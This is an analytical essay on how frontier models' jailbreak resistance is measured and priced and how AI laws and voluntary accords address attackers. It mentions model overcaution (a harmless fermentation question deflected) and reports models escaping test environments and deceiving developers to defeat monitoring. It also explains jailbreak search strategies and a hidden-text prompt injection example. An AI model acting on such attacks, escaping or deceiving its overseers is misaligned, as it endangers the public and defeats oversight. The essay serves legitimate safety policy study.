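Anthropic and the US government had no common measure of how well Claude Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks. In late July 2026, four weeks after the model returned, Adam Gleave's organisation FAR.AI published such a measure. Its AI Security Leaderboard estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models: $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 each for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking is well supported, but the dollar estimates are much less precise than they appear.

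### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried 1,500 combinations on every model, 1,000 of them drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

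The tests used 72 dangerous requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half made the harmful aim plain, while the rest asked for technical details with little legitimate use. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testers began with eight requests per area and continued only if a combination worked on at least four. They tried those that passed on 24 new requests and finally on the full 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

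| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Dangerous requests answered without a jailbreak, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, the testers put each request to each model ten times in plain words. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360, so they would have been rated equal on this test alone. But 46% of the expert's attack combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, compared with none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

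Results also varied by area. The testers found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the problem when it says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The expert's combinations had included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

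The counts are probably too low. An answer counted only if automated graders rated it helpful, relevant and detailed enough. Human reviewers checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the graders missed a third of the dangerous answers to every biological attack, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% and fail the test. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole biology result, since the graders did detect the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. The companies' filters also blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before the model could answer.

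### From test results to a price

FAR.AI's figures of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages. It divided its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and needs to know that it works reliably.

Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries random combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each on eight requests and discards it unless at least four succeed. The rest go through a longer test of 103 requests, including the first eight. That is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the worse one and an 80% chance of correctly accepting the better one. The attacker stops at the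 first combination that passes. The expected cost is

$$c \times (8+95s) \times \frac{N}{W} \times R.$$

Here *c* is the average price of a request, and *s* is the share of combinations expected to pass the short test. The expression in brackets is the average number of requests per combination. *N* is the number of combinations in the experiment and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *N/W* is the average number the attacker has to try. *R* is a correction for near-duplicates. If all the successful combinations are variations on one idea, the model has fewer separate weaknesses than successful combinations, and the correction raises the price.

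Suppose a request costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, and 20 out of 1,000 are expected to pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 requests per combination and tries 50 combinations, which costs $17.50. If near-duplicates double the number of combinations the attacker has to try, the cost rises to $35.

The short test saves the attacker a lot of money, as the paper's estimates show:

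| Model and method | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, short test first | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, long test every time | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long test every time | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

The choice of method can change which area looks weakest. Cyber was Grok's cheapest area by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but it is the most expensive of the four in the model of a single attacker.

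### How finding nothing became $14,000

If no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. The paper instead sets *W* to three, using the same rule of three that applies to a filter with no observed failures. With 1,000 combinations, an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average, which gives a lower limit of $14,200 on the price.

The $14,200 lower limit may be too high. It is the same for every model and area where the testers found nothing, including biology on Grok, with or without the short test. For Grok and Gemini, skipping the short test raised the price roughly five- to elevenfold. The $14,200 therefore appears to include the cost of the long test on almost every combination. If hardly any combination passes the short test, a careful attacker would usually stop after eight requests, and at the same price per request the lower limit would be only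 about $1,100.

FAR.AI's claim that prices varied more than a hundredfold compares $58 with $14,200, but the two figures were calculated differently. If the long test is used every time, Grok's prices are $719 to $954 in the areas where it failed. The $14,200 lower limit is about 15 to 20 times those prices and two to seven times Gemini's.

The models still differ greatly. The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks 77% of the time on Grok and never on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where the 95% upper limit is 0.6%. The ranking stayed the same under each change to the paper's main assumptions.

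The lower limit is also an average. Someone who needs 333 tries on average still has a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if attackers cannot reliably get dangerous help in the five areas by using known or easily found combinations of the listed techniques. Other developers already use defences that achieve this, including filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

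Failing the standard is therefore much more informative than passing, because it means a developer has left out protection its competitors have. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and says it tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back.

The most important omission is attackers who learn from each refusal. The testers used only fixed attacks because adapting them to each model's replies would have cost too much. Cisco's *proprietary problems* suggests how much difference adapting can make. When Cisco, which sells security products, moved from single messages to longer conversations, its attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell on three Amazon models, so a single-message score doesn't reliably predict whether a longer attack will do better.

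Attackers can also choose the model's settings. FAR.AI mostly ran models at a high reasoning level, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. Cisco found that turning reasoning on for an older Grok model cut the success rate of longer attacks by 45 percentage points. An attacker who can turn reasoning off may pay less than the leaderboard's price.

Someone who wants only one set of instructions doesn't need a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on 5% of requests is enough if theirs is among them. However, the price covers only the fees for using the model, and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It excludes labour and the risk that the company closes the account. Gleave thinks closing accounts achieves little at present because resellers make them cheap to replace.

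The price also doesn't measure the value of what the attacker gets. The graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave describes one study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and a later one in which newer models lost almost no accuracy. He concludes that developers should not rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

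Even a correct answer might give attackers little new help. FAR.AI built its grading checklists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model whose weights anyone can download, so an answer can pass by matching what attackers could already get from DeepSeek. A jailbreak that produces such an answer might score zero on Anthropic's severity scale but counts in full on the leaderboard.

### How long skilled attackers take

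Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the strength of safeguards by how many hours experts need to break them. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's team had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested in two years. Breaking one model's safeguards took about 10 minutes, while those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours.

This roughly fortyfold increase is based on only two models, and the team broke the first with a known public attack. Like FAR.AI's prices, the institute's times measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, not the effort of reusing one.

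The institute's times also varied within a single model, from about 10 minutes for other harmful requests to about five hours for help with biological misuse. Across companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The leaderboard results fit this explanation, since Gemini and Grok resisted attacks in biology but not in other areas.

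Gleave says that breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now takes a determined expert weeks. The two teams may measure effort differently, so their figures do not give a growth rate, but both suggest that the effort required is rising. After a decade of expecting attackers to win, Gleave now thinks that defenders can have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed harmful help, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating through a long answer without triggering any monitor. Davies was less optimistic because his team had found more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved.

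Both could be right if breaking a model keeps getting more expensive but remains possible. At $100 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000. That would put off most amateurs, but it is a trivial sum for an intelligence service.

Attackers can also switch to models with downloadable weights, which they can alter and run without the developer's filters. FAR.AI left these models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, but Gleave says none has taken his team more than a few hours to break. Better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would therefore help mainly where those models can do something downloadable ones cannot.

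### Newer models and newer measures

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and July's prices do not apply to them. Safeguards can also change without a new model. In November, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported the results of repeatedly testing models from ten developers on 542 biology questions. Most scores were steady over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57%. A change like that can also affect how easy a model is to attack, so a reported price needs to include the date it was measured.

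Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results. For 54 models, it measures how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, including attempts that take several messages. Results in early December for three models released in November were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

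These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's prices because they do not show whether a few attacks work almost every time or many work occasionally. OpenAI's figures are also consistent with its clean result in July, because an attack can succeed once without being universal.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to find new attacks. In one, participants attacked 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. Skilled attackers are therefore more of a threat than the average success rate suggests, and most other people are less of one.

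Another new measure, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives no credit for answering harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would come top. Fable 5's safety margin is so wide that when Gleave asked how sake is fermented, it passed the question to a weaker model.

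The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreaking methods. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. It tests downloadable models without any added safety filters, since an attacker could run them that way. Its score is therefore useful to a business choosing a model, but it blends everyday behaviour with resistance to attack, so two models could get the same score for different reasons.

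Repeating a request can also get past a model's safeguards. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of 15 downloadable models by the rating company Arena. Acting as agents in an isolated environment, the models carried out dangerous requests in about 15% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%. When Arena made each request five times, the models complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests.

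### When the attack list becomes a pass mark

FAR.AI suggests governments could require suppliers to meet its Minimal Standard. Developers would then have a strong reason to train their safeguards against the listed techniques, which is partly the purpose. Timm and colleagues say their tools could generate millions of attacks for this training. A model trained this way would probably be safer against people who copy attacks from the internet.

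But the score would become weaker evidence of how the model holds up against anyone other than the testers. Suppose a developer trained a filter to recognise only the 1,500 combinations in the July test, much as some airport screeners recognised the testers' bag. The model would get a perfect score, with the price of breaking it listed as above $14,000, while most of the other 100 million combinations might work as well as before.

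Testers can prevent this by drawing new combinations each time. Developers would then have to defend against the 67 techniques more generally. That would be an improvement, but the score still would not measure how the model handles a technique outside the list. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks develop, but between revisions attackers could use new methods that it does not yet test.

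Keeping the tests secret also helps. Gray Swan does not publish its test questions, to keep them out of training data. Four of the five tests in the new Safety Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) are public, which makes them easier to train against. Artificial Analysis raised the share of private data in another of its indexes from 25% to 45% to guard against gaming. It also dropped a public safety test on which models' scores had become too high to tell the models apart.

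But secrecy prevents outsiders from reproducing the result and makes it harder for a developer to contest a bad score. The attacks also become less secret with use, because testing a model through its developer's service sends them to that developer. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. This was responsible, but it made those attacks less useful for the next test.

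A tester could measure the effect by trying both published attacks and new ones of similar difficulty on a model. If the model blocked 99% of the published attacks and 98% of the new ones, its training would seem to have generalised. If it blocked only 60% of the new ones, most of its apparent strength would come from training on the published attacks.

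## What AI laws and commitments require against accidents and against attackers

None of the main AI rules in Europe or the United States sets a pass mark for resisting attack like the one FAR.AI proposed. Most require "appropriate" precautions or ones the developer has chosen for itself. They still differ considerably in how much protection against attackers they are likely to produce. Some explicitly mention attackers, while others mention only faults or broad categories of risk. They also differ in which controls they require, who checks compliance, and whether anyone must test a control by attacking it.

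### Errors and attackers in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components of products such as medical devices. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

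Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It lists attacks such as poisoning training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and giving a model inputs designed to cause mistakes.

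For a program that ranks job applications, paragraph 4 covers a CV that arrives garbled, and paragraph 5 covers a CV with hidden text instructing the program to rank it first. A backup copy of the program might help if the first copy crashes, but the hidden text would probably work on both.

Some cases fit neither paragraph well. A customer who jailbreaks a system they are entitled to use may not be an "unauthorised third party", although a court could decide that trying to defeat the safeguards exceeds the customer's authorisation. Model misbehaviour is even harder to classify, because it involves no third party and a model that bypasses a control to finish its task has not obviously made an error.

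Article 15 also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how well it withstands attackers. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The paragraph on benchmarks does not mention cybersecurity, though its reference to "any other relevant performance metrics" could include it. An employer who buys the ranking program might therefore learn how often it misjudges ordinary applications but nothing about how it handles hidden text.

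Providers assess their own compliance for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, apart from biometrics. Article 15 does not expressly require anyone to attack the system. A provider would struggle to show that its defences against malicious inputs work without trying some of those inputs, but it could choose ones that are easy to block.

### Later deadlines for high-risk systems

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule.

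Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and makers can keep selling new units of the same model. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption is easier to defend for accidents than for attacks. A design that has worked reliably for years will probably keep working under similar conditions. But attackers' methods improve while the design stays the same, and a maker that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid major changes, including ones that would improve security.

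The Omnibus also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This spares companies a second set of paperwork. Buyers will still need to find out whether the declaration covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, or only ordinary software flaws.

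### The ban on sexual imagery and foreseeable circumvention

Another part of the Omnibus deals much more directly with people who get past safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system intended for other purposes if it foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

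One of the Omnibus's recitals explains what "adequate" means, though recitals only guide interpretation and do not bind on their own. Safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. The provider must take into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification" and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

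This is a rough threat model in which a provider has to plan for somebody who rewords a request or copies a trick from an online forum, but apparently not for somebody who retrains the model. That limit is sensible when people can use the model only through the provider's website, but it leaves much less protection when they can download the model and remove its safeguards.

The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence, and the best evidence would come from trying to defeat the safeguards. But testers who try to make a model produce child abuse images may break the law. The Omnibus allows for red-teaming where national law gives the tester a defence, so a provider's ability to test may depend on which country it tests in.

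### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

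The law therefore requires developers to have someone attack these models. But Article 55 does not specify who must do it, how hard they must try, or what result is good enough. A developer could use its own staff and a short list of known jailbreaks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and Article 15.

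The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

In that chapter, safety mitigations limit what a model will do, and developers must make them robust against jailbreaks as well as ordinary failures. Security mitigations protect the model itself from theft and tampering. The two terms therefore do not correspond to accidents and attacks, because jailbreaks are attacks that fall under safety. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the same division in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample of what a developer's own document might look like. Readers who want to know how a company defends against jailbreaks can start with the part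 on safety.

A developer must name the attackers its security mitigations are meant to stop, and these must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a government, and any others it expects. The NRC's design basis threat also concentrates on non-state attackers, but the NRC sets their skills and equipment, whereas AI developers write their own description. A developer has to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, though a company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to claim otherwise.

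Signatories must test whether their safety mitigations withstand attackers, and must normally also bring in independent evaluators. A signatory that searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator may go without one. That exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but signatories could abuse it by offering evaluators poor terms.

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to help show compliance with the Act, but regulators can still find that the company's safeguards fall short. The Omnibus describes the Act's codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity.

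Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the Omnibus extends its authority over applications that companies build on their own models. When the Office takes an enforcement decision about such an application, it must publish the company's name and any penalty. The Bank of England and the NRC do not name the firms or plants that did badly in simulated attacks. Publishing the name and penalty should give companies a stronger incentive to comply, and it carries less risk here if the company fixes the weakness first.

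### What California's SB 53 covers

California requires much less than the EU and relies mainly on disclosure. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. A dangerous model trained with less computing power is not covered, so the state's Department of Technology must review the threshold every year.

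The legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
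- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The first item mostly concerns human attackers, and the third concerns model misbehaviour. The second could involve either. But if a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack on a power grid, the model has acted under human oversight. It also has not evaded its user's control, though a lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's. California's definition of catastrophic risk may therefore exclude human-directed hacking, the danger that led Washington to restrict Fable 5.

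Another part of the definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot escape the law by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer, an excuse that Anthropic's severity scale would allow.

### The published framework and the duty to follow it

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they reduce the danger, and how they protect unreleased models from theft by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

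The developer then has to comply with its own framework, so its promises become enforceable, which is an advance on a voluntary policy. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could comply by promising to attack its safeguards with outside experts for three months before each release, or by promising to "consider appropriate testing", which would be much easier to do.

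The law has the same weakness in its treatment of outside testers. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and the report accompanying each new model must summarise how far they were involved. A developer that used none would have to disclose that but would not have to hire any. Disclosure may still help, since customers and journalists can compare companies.

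SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This could deter the kind of false assurance that Delve's accusers allege. It would not help someone who takes an accurate compliance statement as evidence that the safeguards will stop an attacker.

### Which incidents California must hear about

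Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's definition of these incidents leaves out much that would interest an attacker.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? |
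|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No, unless it leads to another listed incident |
| A researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons | No |
| A terrorist uses that jailbreak in an attack that kills 60 people | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Yes, even if nobody is hurt |
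| A model breaks out of a test and into another company's computers without deceiving its developer, and nobody is hurt | Probably not |

The law thus requires early warning about some deceptive models but not about stolen ones. The Assembly committee explains that legislators made several changes to address objections, including limiting certain types of incident to those that cause harm. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about them.

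A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials hundreds of reports about minor jailbreaks. But the theft of a leading model's weights would be rare and irreversible, and the government might want to know about it before it caused any deaths.

Members of the public can also report critical incidents, but this is little help to a researcher like Barton-Cooper, whose jailbreak would not qualify because it had hurt nobody. The reports are confidential, though the state will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

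### Verification in California, New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step and conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

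SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a company that breaks its promises, but it gives no state agency a right to test a model or attack its safeguards. Officials have to rely heavily on the company's documents and incident reports, and also on employees, whom the law protects if they disclose certain dangers or violations. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover an outside red-teamer who discovers that a company has misdescribed its safeguards.

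An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the audits' purpose as assessing whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. That limits how much dropping the audits matters for defense against attackers, because if a protocol didn't include realistic attacks, an auditor could have confirmed full compliance without trying any.

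Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU's upper limit for the same company would be about 3%. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to delay a release to avoid a $1 million penalty, though it might do so to avoid the publicity.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. An office with its own staff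 could become better at judging companies' claims than one that mainly receives reports.

### The executive order of June 2026

Federal policy has concentrated on attackers but lets companies decide whether to take part. President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 directive. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes its aims, which include working with companies to "harden" government and private computer systems against external threats and protecting American inventions from theft. The quoted aims do not mention accidents.

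CGTN (2026) reports that the order instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteer. Members will look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software and ways to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a different clearinghouse, which would handle jailbreaks of the AI models themselves.

The order also led to a voluntary framework for testing models. The White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Companies can submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before public release, and the framework's threshold is classified.

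Government testers could be very useful because they may know attack methods that a company's own red team does not. Thirty days is also long enough for serious work, since skilled testers now take weeks to break the best-defended models. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to submit its model. And because the threshold is classified, the public cannot tell whether a model that went through the process met a demanding standard, an easy one or none at all.

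### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

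1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
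3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The provision on hacking followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached systems outside their test environments. It makes the accord unusually direct about model misbehaviour. The accord covers human attackers only indirectly, through the cyber, biological and chemical risks that controls should address.

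The accord does not require anyone to attack the controls. A check that they work "as intended" resembles NIST's definition of a control assessment, which can include an attack but need not. An auditor could send a classifier some plainly dangerous requests, see it block them and report that it works. That would establish little, since FAR.AI's results show that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every plain request but was easy to jailbreak. A more ambitious auditor could answer the same question much more informatively by hiring a red team.

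The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it only "a start". According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually follow.

In early December, the companies met with an administration task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting.

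The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards. A good auditor could use that month to argue for standards that include realistic attacks. However, the standards are internal, so each company can decide how demanding its own will be. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, and the companies choose them, which has not worked well for payment cards. Letting companies choose may work better here if the auditors publish their methods and results, because there are only six companies and other researchers regularly test most of their models.

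### Three proposals in Congress

The newsletter Transformer compares the three main congressional proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law in early December 2026. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

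The power to block a release would give officials a clearer legal basis than the export controls they used against Fable 5, but it would not by itself settle how easy or harmful a jailbreak has to be before the government steps in. Under the MONITOR Act especially, protection against attackers would depend on what the regulator tested before giving approval.

Resident evaluators could attack safeguards throughout development and see more than a tester who arrives shortly before release. The liability rule in the same draft seems better suited to accidents and model misbehaviour. It might not apply to a developer whose model a criminal had jailbroken, if a court decided that the user intended the harmful action. But a developer could not avoid liability for a model's own unintended actions just by showing that it had followed a checklist, unless Congress added such a defence.

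### The instruments compared

In this table, a check counts as an attack only if somebody has to try to defeat the control.

| Instrument | Threat named | Control required | Who checks | Must anyone attack the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | Errors and faults; separately, unauthorised third parties | Resilience to both, with measures suited to the risk | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases | Not expressly |
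| EU ban on abusive sexual imagery (applies now) | Misuse, including foreseeable circumvention | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | Regulators | Not expressly, but the provider needs evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies now) | Systemic risks; threats to the model's cybersecurity | Risk reduction and adequate cybersecurity | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, though the developer can do it |
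| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Jailbreakers, insiders, non-state outsiders and other expected attackers | Safety and security mitigations | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the AI Office | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (applies now) | Certain catastrophic misuse and model misbehaviour | A published framework that the developer must follow | The Attorney General, using documents and reports | No |
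| Testing framework under the June 2026 order (voluntary) | Threshold classified | Early government access to models | Government testers | No duty to take part |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models that hack | Four layers of internal and external oversight | An auditor that the company hires | No |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Dangerous advanced models | No binding federal safety standards | A Commerce Department regulator | Would depend on the evaluations |
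| MONITOR Act (not law) | Dangerous advanced models | Approval before release | A Commerce Department regulator | Would depend on the evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Dangerous advanced models; unintended actions | Evaluators inside companies; liability for harm | A Commerce Department regulator and the courts | Would depend on the evaluations |

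## How mandated minimums affect laboratory engineering and public assurance

A legal minimum for AI safeguards could make careless developers adopt protections that others already have, or it could lead careful developers to stop improving theirs once they comply. It also affects what the public can infer when a company says it has met its obligations.

### Whether the minimum becomes the target

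The first argument for a minimum is that it would make the companies below it improve. In FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to jailbreak than two competitors' models. A rule requiring the defences those competitors already used would have made xAI and Google strengthen theirs.

A rule also saves engineers from arguing for each basic precaution. Someone who wants to delay a test until monitoring is in place can cite the rule instead of convincing a manager that something is likely to go wrong. And if every developer has to bear the cost of precautions, none falls behind its competitors by being careful. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds 20% to OpenAI's computing needs during development, an expense that a less careful rival could avoid.

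Zeltser argues the opposite in *Could Regulatory Compliance Encourage Weaker Security?*. A company that complies with PCI DSS and then suffers a breach can tell customers that it did what society expected. This may soften public criticism and help in court, so the company has less reason to consider threats that the standard leaves out. Security budgets are also limited, and managers will tend to spend them on whatever the assessor checks.

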